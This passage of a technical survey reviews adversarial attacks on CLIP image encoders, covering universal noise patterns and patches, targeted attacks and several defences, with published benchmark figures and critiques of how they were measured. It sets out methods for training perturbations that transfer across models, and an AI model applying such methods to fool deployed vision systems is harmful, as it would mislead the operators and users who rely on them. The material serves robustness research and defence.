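because the attacker can always leave the text alone. For the left side to measure real errors, every permitted $t'$ must still describe the image, and the one-word budget does not guarantee that.

A test of the image encoder's vulnerability should change only the image, although the attacker may still use the original text as guidance. Changing only the text measures the text encoder's vulnerability, provided the changes preserve the right answer. Comparing the two attacks' success rates shows which attack is stronger at the budgets tested, but not which encoder is weaker in general, because allowing a second word change or a larger pixel budget can reverse the ranking.

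Changing a word as well as the pixels makes little practical difference when the attacker has CLIP's weights, because image noise guided by the original captions already defeats nearly every search. It matters much more in transfer attacks, where much of the success has come from the changed word. If a paper reports a joint transfer rate without an image-only rate, readers can't tell how much of the damage came from the pixels, or how many of the counted failures were correct answers to a changed caption.

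## Can one noise pattern work on every image, or force a chosen result?

An attacker can compute one noise pattern and add it to any picture. On CLIP encoders that weren't used to train it, the strongest published pattern with a budget of 12/255 removes about 76% of zero-shot classification accuracy, 72% of text-retrieval recall and 66% of image-retrieval recall. A pattern can also push every picture towards one chosen label or caption. This nearly always works when the class list is short, but less than half the time in text retrieval.

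### Training one pattern on many images

A universal perturbation is a pattern $\delta$ that raises the attacker's objective on average over a set of training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+\delta).$$

The usual method is PGD with one pattern shared across many images. At each step, the attacker adds the current pattern to a batch of images, averages the gradients, and uses the average to update the pattern. Gradient components specific to one image mostly cancel in the average, so the pattern keeps the components that disturb many images.

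The attacker does this training only once. Applying the pattern to a new picture then takes one addition per colour value, whereas ten-step PGD runs the model forward and backward ten times for each picture. The attacker also doesn't need to see the picture in advance.

A universal pattern needs a larger budget, typically 12/255, which is six times the usual per-image budget in retrieval studies. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, the attack's success rate fell sharply at 4/255 and rose only slightly when the budget increased from 12/255 to 16/255.

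Noise computed for one image works much less well on other images than a pattern designed for all of them. In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise that Co-Attack had computed for one image to other images. For a retrieval system built on CLIP's ViT-B/16, this lowered mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, by 14.5 points in text retrieval and 5 points in image retrieval. Their own universal patch lowered it by 66 and 65.5 points, respectively.

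### Patches that cover 3% of the picture

AdvCLIP is an early universal attack on CLIP. It puts a visible patch in the bottom right corner of each image, covering 3% of the picture. A generator network produces the patch from a fixed random input. The generator is trained to move each patched image's embedding away from those of the clean image and its caption. It is also trained to change which images are neighbours in the embedding space, because an image can move a long way and still be closest to its old caption. A second network, the discriminator, helps make the patched images look natural.

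Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker has CLIP but not the extra layers a user trains on top of it for a particular task. Their "attack success rate" is simply the drop in accuracy or average precision.

In their paper on sample-agnostic perturbations, Zheng and colleagues trained a stronger patch by treating captions as the boundaries of a classifier. The boundary for each wrong caption is where the image would score equally with that caption and the correct one.

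For each training picture, the attack takes the ten highest-scoring wrong captions and looks for a change to the patch that makes all ten score just above the correct one. This should push the correct caption out of the top ten and so lower R@10 as well. The attack adds the change to the shared patch and goes on to the next picture. For image retrieval, the caption stays fixed and the patch changes how the images score against it.

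The patch measures 38 by 38 pixels, about 3% of a 224-by-224 image. Zheng's group trained it on 1,000 Flickr30K images, which took about 18 hours on one graphics card. The table gives R@1 after white-box attacks, with text retrieval first and image retrieval second.

| Encoder | AdvCLIP, Flickr30K | Caption-boundary patch, Flickr30K | Caption-boundary patch, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2.30% / 19.98% | 0.10% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.18% |
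| ViT-B/32 | 10.80% / 25.68% | 0.50% / 3.72% | 0.38% / 2.00% |
| ViT-L/14 | 4.80% / 18.28% | 0.10% / 0.52% | 0.12% / 0.32% |

Without an attack, image-retrieval recall on Flickr30K was between 58.80% and 64.84% for these encoders, so the newer patch defeats at least 93% of the image searches that would otherwise succeed. One patch does almost as much damage as noise computed separately for each picture and guided by every caption, but the patch is visible.

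Zheng's group also trained patterns that cover the whole image. A pattern with a total size (Euclidean norm) of at most 2,000 generally did more damage than one that could change each value by up to 10/255, even though a pattern that used the full 10/255 everywhere would have a norm of about 3,880. Universal noise evidently works better when it is concentrated in parts of the image, as it is in a patch.

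### Why universal attacks stop at chance

The same patches, trained only for retrieval, also break zero-shot classification. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with patch | Random guessing | Correct label in top five, with patch | Random guessing, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 62.42% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.5% |
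| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66.56% | 1.62% | 1% | 5.82% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.10% | 10.67% | 10% | 53.04% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that datasets with fewer classes are harder to attack because the boundaries between classes are further apart. For this encoder, a simpler explanation is that accuracy has fallen to chance. If the patch overrides the rest of the image, CLIP gives nearly every image the same label, which is right a tenth of the time when there are ten equally common classes. Accuracy stayed above chance on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so distance from the boundaries may still matter for those encoders.

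Per-image noise can go below chance because it pushes each picture away from its own correct label. Ten-step PGD left CLIP with less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A universal pattern that hides the picture can't do this. With $C$ equally common classes and clean accuracy $A$, its success rate, measured as a relative drop in accuracy, is at most about

$$\frac{A-1/C}{A}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 90.1%, the limit is 88.9%, so a universal attack that scores 88% is close to it.

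### X-Transfer: one pattern, up to 64 surrogates

Both patches above require access to the victim model's own image encoder. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) instead trained patterns on public CLIP-type encoders and tested them on nine different models. These were five of OpenAI's original CLIP models (two ResNets and three ViTs) and four later models by other developers, including a SigLIP model and the very large ViT-bigG/14.

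The objective uses no text. Training lowers the cosine similarity between each image's clean and attacked embeddings, averaged over the surrogate models. It makes one pass through ImageNet with a step size of 0.5/255 and a perturbation budget of 12/255.

Computing gradients on 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time: 4 out of 16, 8 out of 32 or 16 out of 64. It picks the encoders with the highest values of

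$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how similar encoder $i$ still finds the clean and attacked images, $n_i$ is how often X-Transfer has used that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the second favours those that X-Transfer has seldom tried. With 16 surrogates, using four per step took 2.3 days of graphics-card time, compared with 8.0 days for using all 16.

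Huang's group applied each pattern to every test image and left all text unchanged. They define ASR as the drop in accuracy or recall divided by the clean value, which gives the minimum ASR used earlier. The table shows averages across the nine victim models, with retrieval measured on MSCOCO at R@1.

| Pattern | Surrogates | Classification, eight datasets | ImageNet alone | TR | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
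| ETU | 1 CLIP encoder | 49.8% | 34.1% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| C-PGC, image noise only | 1 CLIP encoder | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| Meta-UAP | 3 ordinary classifiers | 50.8% | 30.9% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| X-Transfer's objective | 1 CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| X-Transfer | 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| X-Transfer | 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| X-Transfer | 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

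*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU, a universal attack that changes only the image. *One Perturbation is Enough* introduced C-PGC, which normally changes a word as well as the image. AdvCLIP, also in the test, averaged only about 3% in classification.

X-Transfer with 64 surrogates beats the best earlier pattern by 24 points in classification, 28 in text retrieval and 30 in image retrieval. The true gain may be slightly larger, because ETU and C-PGC trained their patterns on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, one of the nine victim models.

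Nearly all of the gain comes from using more surrogates, since X-Transfer's objective does no better than the older methods with a single surrogate. Choosing surrogates by the formula matters much less. With 16 surrogates, it gave 69.2% in classification, against 66.9% for random selection. But more surrogates don't help every objective. When Huang and colleagues combined ETU's objective with the same 16 surrogates, its classification score fell from 49.8% to 48.2%.

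Some of the later gains may come from surrogates that are closely related to the victim models. The set of 64 surrogates includes a larger SigLIP model trained on the same data as the SigLIP victim, and several models trained on the same MetaCLIP data as ViT-bigG/14. None of the surrogates was trained on the same dataset as OpenAI's five models, so those five are a better test of how well the attack transfers to unrelated models.

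The patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, but CLIP's labels don't match that appearance. With one pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray" and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures "ship". Its most common label was "cheese factory" on SUN397, a collection of scenes, and "cheese plate" on Food-101. These results fit the idea that a universal pattern works by adding the same strong content to every picture.

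Huang and colleagues also trained patches. With 64 surrogates, these reached 96.0% in classification and essentially 100% in both retrieval tasks, compared with 49.9%, 64.2% and 49.0% with 16 surrogates. The improvement may come partly from larger patches, because training penalises a patch's area but doesn't fix it, and the penalty was a third as strong with 64 surrogates as with 16.

### Is classification or retrieval easier to defeat with the same pattern?

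The same noise is about equally effective against classification and retrieval. Classification has the highest average success rate because of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (traffic signs), where the pattern with 64 surrogates succeeds between 87.6% and 97.8% of the time. CIFAR images are tiny and become blurry when enlarged, so they have little detail to counteract the noise. The other five datasets average 66.0%, about the same as image retrieval and below text retrieval at 71.8%.

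Every universal pattern in the study hurt text retrieval 4 to 10 points more than image retrieval. But per-image noise computed without text reduces performance on both tasks by almost the same relative amount.

A likely reason is that the benchmark attacks the whole gallery. Suppose the pattern moves every image embedding $v$ by the same shift $a$. In text retrieval, the lead of the right caption $r$ over a wrong one $w$ becomes

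$$(v+a)\cdot(r-w)=v\cdot(r-w)+a\cdot(r-w),$$

so the shift can reverse their order. In image retrieval, a query $q$ compares the right image $v$ with another image $u$, and both have moved:

$$q\cdot(v+a)-q\cdot(u+a)=q\cdot(v-u).$$

If a pattern moved every image equally, the shift would cancel out and the order would stay the same. Real patterns don't move every image equally, so they still do damage, but they lose part of their effect.

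Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with their patches. On ViT-B/16, a patch trained only against text retrieval cut text-retrieval recall on Flickr30K to 1.60% but left image-retrieval recall at 25.92%. They explain that all the images move away from their captions together, so the images' ranking changes little. A patch trained against image retrieval cut recall on the two tasks to 0.00% and 0.08%. The effect varies between encoders. On ViT-L/14, the patch trained against text retrieval also cut image-retrieval recall to 1.56%.

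If an attacker controls only one picture, the other images' embeddings don't shift, so that picture's shift no longer cancels out. The benchmark's image-retrieval rate may therefore understate the risk that a universal pattern could hide the picture.

### What does a universal word add?

C-PGC adds a universal text change to the image noise. It replaces the most important word in every caption with the same adversarial word, or one of a few. A generator produces the image noise. Reversing CLIP's own training objective, it learns to push each image away from its correct captions and towards captions that are very unlike it. The noise is limited to 12/255 and the text change to one word per caption.

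*One Perturbation is Enough* compares this joint attack with image-only ETU at R@1:

| Surrogate → victim | Dataset | ETU, image only, TR / IR | C-PGC, image and word, TR / IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, white-box | Flickr30K | 84.14% / 90.45% | 88.92% / 93.05% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | Flickr30K | 57.51% / 65.51% | 66.06% / 75.42% |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | Flickr30K | 21.92% / 40.51% | 40.89% / 65.77% |
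| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | MSCOCO | 82.07% / 83.41% | 81.58% / 86.50% |

In the last row, image noise alone defeats over 80% of searches on a CLIP encoder that the attacker didn't use, and changing a word adds almost nothing. Per-image PGD without text, at 8/255, defeated only 13% to 17% of searches on Flickr30K for the same pair of models. ETU's larger budget explains part of the difference. Training on thousands of pictures probably also helps, for the same reason that computing gradients on many altered copies helps per-image transfer attacks.

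These comparisons can't isolate the word's effect, because ETU and C-PGC also use different noise. When Huang's group tested C-PGC's noise without the word, it led ETU by only 3.6 points in text retrieval and 2.9 in image retrieval. In its own paper, C-PGC led ETU by an average of 17.76 points on unseen models with Flickr30K. The two tests used different victim models and calculated ASR differently, but the word probably accounts for much of the larger lead.

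*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Its method, HRA, trains image noise with a budget of 12/255. To keep the pattern from fitting one surrogate too closely, HRA smooths each update with the previous gradient and with gradients from a few trial steps ahead. For the text, it searches the training captions for a word that changes the meaning of many other captions when inserted, then replaces the most important word with it. The table gives the ASR in percent on Flickr30K at R@1, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and text retrieval listed first.

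| Victim | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, white-box | 80.49 / 89.34 | 36.32 / 67.88 | 90.55 / 95.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.43 / 76.35 | 40.49 / 74.37 | 76.63 / 88.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 65.52 / 74.52 | 41.63 / 74.65 | 77.39 / 88.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | 28.34 / 45.72 | 41.47 / 64.84 | 54.97 / 79.35 |
| ViT-L/14 | 36.81 / 66.33 | 32.02 / 61.56 | 61.84 / 85.73 |
| ALBEF | 20.33 / 21.23 | 22.73 / 57.95 | 40.98 / 70.28 |
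| TCL | 24.34 / 24.38 | 35.30 / 69.12 | 52.37 / 76.95 |

The white-box figures for both changes come from the paper's main results. For text retrieval, the main results give 90.55%, but the paper's component test gives 99.05%, which is probably an error. If the two changes worked independently, the joint rate would be about 88%.

Against the two CLIP ResNets, the image noise alone achieves 84% to 88% of the joint success rate. Against ViT-B/32, ALBEF and TCL, changing the word has more effect than the noise in both tasks. An operator who accepts images but not text from outsiders therefore faces nearly the full threat with the ResNets, but a much smaller threat than the joint figures suggest with the other three models.

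HRA's text-only success rates for image retrieval, between 58% and 75%, are far above the roughly 39% that one-word BERT-Attack achieves on CLIP-ViT. The word HRA inserts is unrelated to the picture, so many of these failures may be reasonable answers to a damaged query. When HRA replaced a random word instead of inserting one, the joint image-retrieval rate on ViT-B/32 fell from 79.35% to 68.91%.

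### Forcing a chosen label or caption

X-Transfer can also train a pattern that pulls every image towards one text. It raises the average similarity between the attacked images and a target description chosen by the attacker. Huang and colleagues tested ten such targets, again at 12/255 and on the same nine victims. For classification, they added the target to the list of classes and counted a success only when CLIP chose it. These are the results with 64 surrogates:

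| Test | Any error (untargeted pattern) | Chosen answer (targeted pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| STL10 | 57.1% | 92.7% |
| Food-101 | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 64.6% | 54.5% |
| Text retrieval, MSCOCO | 71.8% | 42.3% |

The targeted rates for CIFAR-10 and STL10 are higher than the untargeted ones, although forcing one particular answer should be harder than causing any error. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted rate is close to its ceiling of about 89%, because some labels would still be correct by chance even if the noise hid every picture. The targeted test has no such ceiling, because the target is a class that the testers add to the list of possible answers, and it is never the correct one. Untargeted noise also moves a picture away from its clean embedding in any direction, so the picture may still be closer to its own class than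 to the other nine, whereas targeted noise moves it towards the added class.

Forcing a chosen result is harder when the target has more competition. A target description that scores higher than ten class names may still score lower than one of ImageNet's thousand classes or one of thousands of captions. Targeted success rates therefore need to be reported with the number of competing answers, and separately from error rates.

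For image retrieval, Huang and colleagues ran a more realistic test than the usual benchmark. They altered one randomly chosen picture in a gallery of 3,900 MSCOCO images, searched for the target text and recorded the picture's rank. With 64 surrogates, the average rank was 167.5, compared with about 1,950 for a picture placed at random. That is within the top 5%, but someone would usually have to scroll a long way to find the picture. With 16 surrogates, the average rank was 233.

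Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, take a different approach, in which the target is a picture. They train a network that turns any target picture into noise, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise a new pattern for each target:

1. CLIP's ViT-B/32 computes the target picture's embedding.
2. The network converts the embedding into a noise pattern.
3. The attacker adds the pattern to an unrelated picture, which CLIP should then treat as the target.

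During training, the network learns to make the altered picture's embedding closer to the target's than to those of the other pictures in the batch. Zhang, Ye and colleagues first trained the network on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, then fine-tuned it for retrieval with additional surrogate models. The noise depends on the target but not on the picture it is added to.

Retrieval recall now measures the attacker's success. In text retrieval, the altered picture has to return the target picture's captions. In image retrieval, those captions have to return the altered picture. The results on MSCOCO are for encoders other than the ViT-B/32 that supplied the embeddings:

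| Victim | TR, R@1 | TR, R@10 | IR, R@1 | IR, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14.8% | 48.0% | 17.59% | 56.05% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.0% | 47.4% | 15.67% | 53.54% |
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 12.0% | 46.8% | 14.79% | 53.06% |

These rates are well above those of the other methods in the study, the best of which reached 6.8% for text retrieval and 11.11% for image retrieval at R@1 on ViT-B/16. Additional surrogate models help here too. Without them, AnyAttack's R@1 on ViT-L/14 fell to 4.8% for text retrieval and 8.20% for image retrieval.

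Counting the top ten results instead of only the first makes untargeted attacks harder, but it makes it easier to get a chosen answer into the results. AnyAttack's success rate at R@10 is therefore three to four times its rate at R@1. The noise often moves an image close to the target, but another caption or image still scores higher than the target.

The size of the collection matters for the same reason. All of AnyAttack's text-retrieval figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests the test used 500 images instead of MSCOCO's usual 5,000. With the same noise, the target would probably reach the top ten less often in the full collection, where it would have about ten times as many competitors.

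## How far do defences reduce image-only success?

The best-tested defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked pictures. At a budget of 1/255, the better versions cut the attack success rate in zero-shot classification from about 99% to between a third and a half, but the encoder then mislabels more clean pictures. Other defences leave the encoder unchanged and try to repair each incoming picture. They usually reduce clean accuracy less, and some report higher accuracy under attack, but mostly in tests where the attacker doesn't take the defence into account.

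### Two training objectives

Fine-tuning alternates between using PGD to compute noise against the current image encoder and adjusting that encoder's weights so that the noise does less damage. The text encoder stays unchanged.

TeCoA, the 2023 method by Mao and colleagues, trains attacked images to match the right class description. With $\theta$ for the image encoder's weights and $s_\theta$ for the score they produce, *Robustness in Both Domains* gives an objective equivalent to

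$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_{y_i})/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_j)/T}}\right].$$

The inner maximum is the usual cross-entropy attack, and the outer minimum trains the encoder against it. This teaches the encoder to separate the classes in the training set, but does not preserve the positions of images relative to other text, so matching images to text outside that class list can become less accurate.

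FARE, which *Robust CLIP* introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new one to give the attacked image the embedding that the clean image used to have:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The inner maximum includes the case where the attacker adds no noise, so a low value also keeps clean images close to their old embeddings. Text that matched an image before should therefore still match it.

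Lu and colleagues, in their 2026 study of CLIP's uncertainty, add a second term to TeCoA's objective and call the result UCAT. For each class $k$, they turn the similarity score into a positive number, $\alpha_k=e^{(s(x,t_k)+1)/0.07}$. The relative sizes of these numbers show which classes CLIP favours, and their total shows how strongly the picture matches the classes overall. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. UCAT trains the encoder to minimise

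$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{attacked}})\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{clean}})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a clean photograph of a wolf scores 0.30 for "wolf", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.15 for "car". TeCoA pushes "wolf" up and treats the other two simply as wrong answers. UCAT also penalises the encoder if "dog" stops being a close second, or if all three scores fall together.

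### What fine-tuning gains and what it costs

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 with six methods on TinyImageNet, then tested it on sixteen datasets against perturbations of up to 1/255. PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA are other fine-tuning methods, published between 2024 and 2026.

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | ASR, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 0.51% | 99.2% |
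| FARE | 53.00% | 2.33% | 95.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72% | 17.88% | 66.7% |
| Comp-TGA | 52.09% | 26.24% | 49.6% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 28.74% | 34.4% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 30.52% | 38.9% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 30.58% | 43.5% |

TeCoA has the lowest ASR partly because it mislabels more than half of the clean pictures, which leaves the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. UCAT has a higher ASR but gives more correct answers than TeCoA both with and without an attack. Reporting the ASR of a defended model without its clean accuracy is therefore misleading.

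Most of UCAT's advantage over TeCoA is recovered clean accuracy. Its second term, a KL divergence, adds 10.3 points of clean accuracy but only 1.8 points under AutoAttack. When Lu and colleagues swapped the two distributions in this term, clean accuracy fell to 36.72% and accuracy under attack to 24.36%, both lower than without the term.

PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue samples, distorts the averages. All the encoders score close to chance on its clean images. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA still gets 46.79% right and TGA-ZSR 48.00%, compared with 29.51% for UCAT, but those two may only be giving nearly the same answer for every image. Without PCAM, UCAT's lead over TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack grows from 0.06 points to 1.3 points. UCAT has a real weakness on EuroSAT's satellite images, where it keeps 2.26% accuracy, compared with 11.42% for TeCoA.

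### The training images matter as much as the method

The results in the table above, where FARE seems to give almost no protection, come from fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, a small set of low-resolution pictures. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set. The next table averages their results over the fourteen datasets other than ImageNet, under the stronger of the two attacks they ran.

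| Image encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Under attack | ASR, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 65.3% | 0.6% | 99.1% |
| TeCoA | 55.6% | 37.2% | 33.1% |
| FARE | 61.2% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| UCAT | 59.8% | 37.6% | 37.1% |

Leaving out ImageNet keeps the test zero-shot. It also avoids an apparent misprint. The paper lists FARE's clean ImageNet accuracy as 85.01%, the same figure as for Caltech-101 and far above what this encoder otherwise reaches.

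With the larger training set, FARE loses about 4 points of clean accuracy and resists attack almost as well as the other two. FARE trains without labels, so it may need more varied and detailed pictures to learn which pixel changes to ignore, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. A weak FARE baseline in a paper may therefore be due to the training data.

### Larger budgets and larger encoders

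Defences protect less as the noise grows. When Lu and colleagues trained and attacked at 2/255, again with TinyImageNet, UCAT's accuracy fell from 45.21% on clean images to 20.67% under AutoAttack, so the attack overturned at least 54% of its correct answers. Training had already lowered the encoder's clean accuracy by 19 points. TGA-ZSR kept 20.02% accuracy under PGD but only 12.30% under AutoAttack.

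Xing and colleagues attacked TeCoA and PMG-AFT with only ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the perturbation size both had been trained against. Accuracy fell from 35.57% to 10.03% for TeCoA and from 37.58% to 10.70% for PMG-AFT, so the ASR was at least 71% for each.

Larger encoders fare better. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports results at 2/255 on thirteen datasets for much bigger models, whose image encoders had FARE training on ImageNet:

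| Model | Clean, before and after hardening | Under attack, before and after | ASR after hardening, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 71.6% → 66.3% | 0.0% → 41.3% | 37.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% → 70.9% | 0.0% → 45.9% | 35.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 76.9% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 41.7% | 39.6% |

Results vary widely between datasets. Under attack, the hardened ViT-L/14 keeps 89.7% accuracy on STL10's ten everyday classes, an ASR of about 9%. On Stanford Cars, accuracy falls from 71.6% to 27.8%, and on aircraft models from 24.6% to 6.0%. Fine-tuning makes the embedding move less, but a small move is still enough to change the prediction when the margins between classes are thin. Fine-tuning also lowers clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 63.4% to 28.7%, so a model that loses only 5 points on average can still become unusable for a particular task.

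Fine-tuning also helps when CLIP names several objects. In the MSCOCO labelling test, 41.55% of UCAT's top three labels are correct without an attack. Under the CW attack, this falls to 31.39% at 2/255 and 21.33% at 4/255. Ordinary CLIP scores about four points higher without an attack but far lower at both attack budgets.

### A robust text encoder does not stop image noise

*Robustness in Both Domains* also makes the text encoder more robust, using a method called LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to text. The attack changes one character of a caption, and LEAF trains the encoder to keep the altered caption's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered caption.

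The paper then combines ordinary and hardened encoders. Its image test is ImageNet with noise of up to 2/255. Its text test is AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, with a one-character change to each article. There, CLIP compares the article with one picture per topic, so the text is the attacked input and the pictures stay fixed. The results for ViT-L/14 are:

| Hardened encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, image attack | AG-News, clean | AG-News, text attack |
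|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening only the text encoder leaves accuracy under image noise at 0.0%, and the result is the same for ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. The attack changes the image and not the class descriptions, so a more robust text encoder doesn't reduce how far the image embedding moves.

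Text hardening can even lower image classification accuracy. When LEAF allowed character changes that create new English words, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. This trains the encoder to treat "bear" and "beer" as equivalent, and the paper found that it also moves the class descriptions closer together. Forbidding new words limited the loss to about 2 points.

The two encoders were trained separately, and the paper did not test an attack that optimises image noise and text changes together. A model that resists each attack alone may not resist the two combined.

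### Repairing the picture when it arrives

Fine-tuning a large encoder takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on clean images. A test-time defence is instead designed to counteract the adversarial noise just before CLIP produces its output.

Xing and colleagues build theirs, test-time counterattacks (TTC), on an oddity of attacked pictures, whose embeddings barely move under small random noise. It works as follows:

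1. TTC adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the incoming picture and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length.
2. If the embedding moves by 20% or more, TTC treats the picture as clean and keeps only the random noise.
3. Otherwise it runs two steps of PGD that push the embedding away from its current position, in any direction.
4. It blends the noise from the random start and the two steps, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%.

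In the paper's own tests against ten-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 2.70% to 39.17%. Average clean accuracy fell only from 61.51% to 59.75%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 10.3 points. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps, average accuracy was 20.63% under attack and 55.99% on clean images.

TTC can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. It raised accuracy under attack from 20.00% to 33.85% on FARE, but only from 26.54% to 29.06% on TeCoA. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to all small pixel changes. This weakens both the attacker's noise and TTC's counter-noise.

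TTC has a place to leave but no destination. Nie and colleagues supply one in Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), which relies on the finding that attacked embeddings change abruptly when a filter removes fine detail. CSR blurs the picture to get $x_{\text{low}}$ and compares the two embeddings. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, it passes the original picture on unchanged. Otherwise it takes three PGD steps to find a correction $\rho$, limited to 4/255, that raises

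$$\cos\big(f(x+\rho),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\rho),f(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards the blurred image's embedding, and the second pushes it away from the attacked image's embedding. CSR keeps the best of the corrections it tries. On the general-object datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone, and 69.8% with both.

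An older approach, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), runs CLIP on nine flipped and cropped views of the image and combines the results. R-TPT adjusts the text prompts for each image. The table compares these defences' average results over sixteen datasets, from tests by Nie and colleagues on ViT-B/16.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
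| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Blurring alone | 60.4% | 34.5% | 18.6% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 30.5% |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 52.4% |

The last column shows the average of the paper's group results, weighted by the number of datasets in each group. The clean figure for blurring is the average of the sixteen individual results, which the paper gives as 56.7%.

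CSR is also fast, taking 4.2 milliseconds for a clean image and 26.2 milliseconds for an attacked one. CLIP without a defence takes 3.4 milliseconds, and R-TPT takes about 176.

TTC does much worse here than in its own paper. The encoder explains part of the difference, since Nie and colleagues measured about 31% for TTC on ViT-B/32 at 1/255. TTE's results also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about four points in Xing and colleagues' tests.

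### Compression and rounding

Operators often compress or simplify uploaded pictures for other reasons, which might also remove some adversarial noise. JPEG compression discards fine detail, much as blurring does, so the blurring results give a rough idea of how well strong compression would work, with a useful gain against faint noise and a smaller one against strong noise. Light compression preserves more of the detail and therefore more of the adversarial noise.

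A short calculation suggests that reducing the bit depth, which means storing fewer distinct colour values, does not fully erase a change of two steps out of 255. With 5 bits instead of 8, each group of eight neighbouring values becomes one. If the original values are spread evenly within their groups, a change of two steps disappears in three quarters of cases. In the remaining quarter, it crosses into the next group and becomes a change of eight steps, so the average change is still two.

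Rounding therefore keeps the attacker's pattern on average and adds something like random noise on top, which does little to restore the correct labels.

### Did the attacker know about the defence?

The figures for fine-tuning and test-time repair come from tests in which the attacker knows different amounts about the defence. A fine-tuned encoder's defence is in its weights, so when Lu and colleagues attack UCAT through its own gradients, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. In their main tests of CSR, Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights but doesn't know what the user does to the image afterwards. UCAT's 30.58% and CSR's 58.1% therefore don't show that CSR is the stronger defence.

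CSR's results suggest that the attack didn't take the defence into account. CSR is more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, scoring 31.2% versus 22.7% on aircraft models and 22.9% versus 16.6% on Country211. An attacker who could test each picture against the defended system could leave it unchanged whenever changing it didn't help, so accuracy under the best attack can't exceed clean accuracy.

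Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images carry information about where the boundary between classes lies. This is plausible because PGD used the true label to choose the direction of its perturbation, so reversing that direction can reveal the label. If so, the defence gains the extra accuracy only because the attacker did not guard against this.

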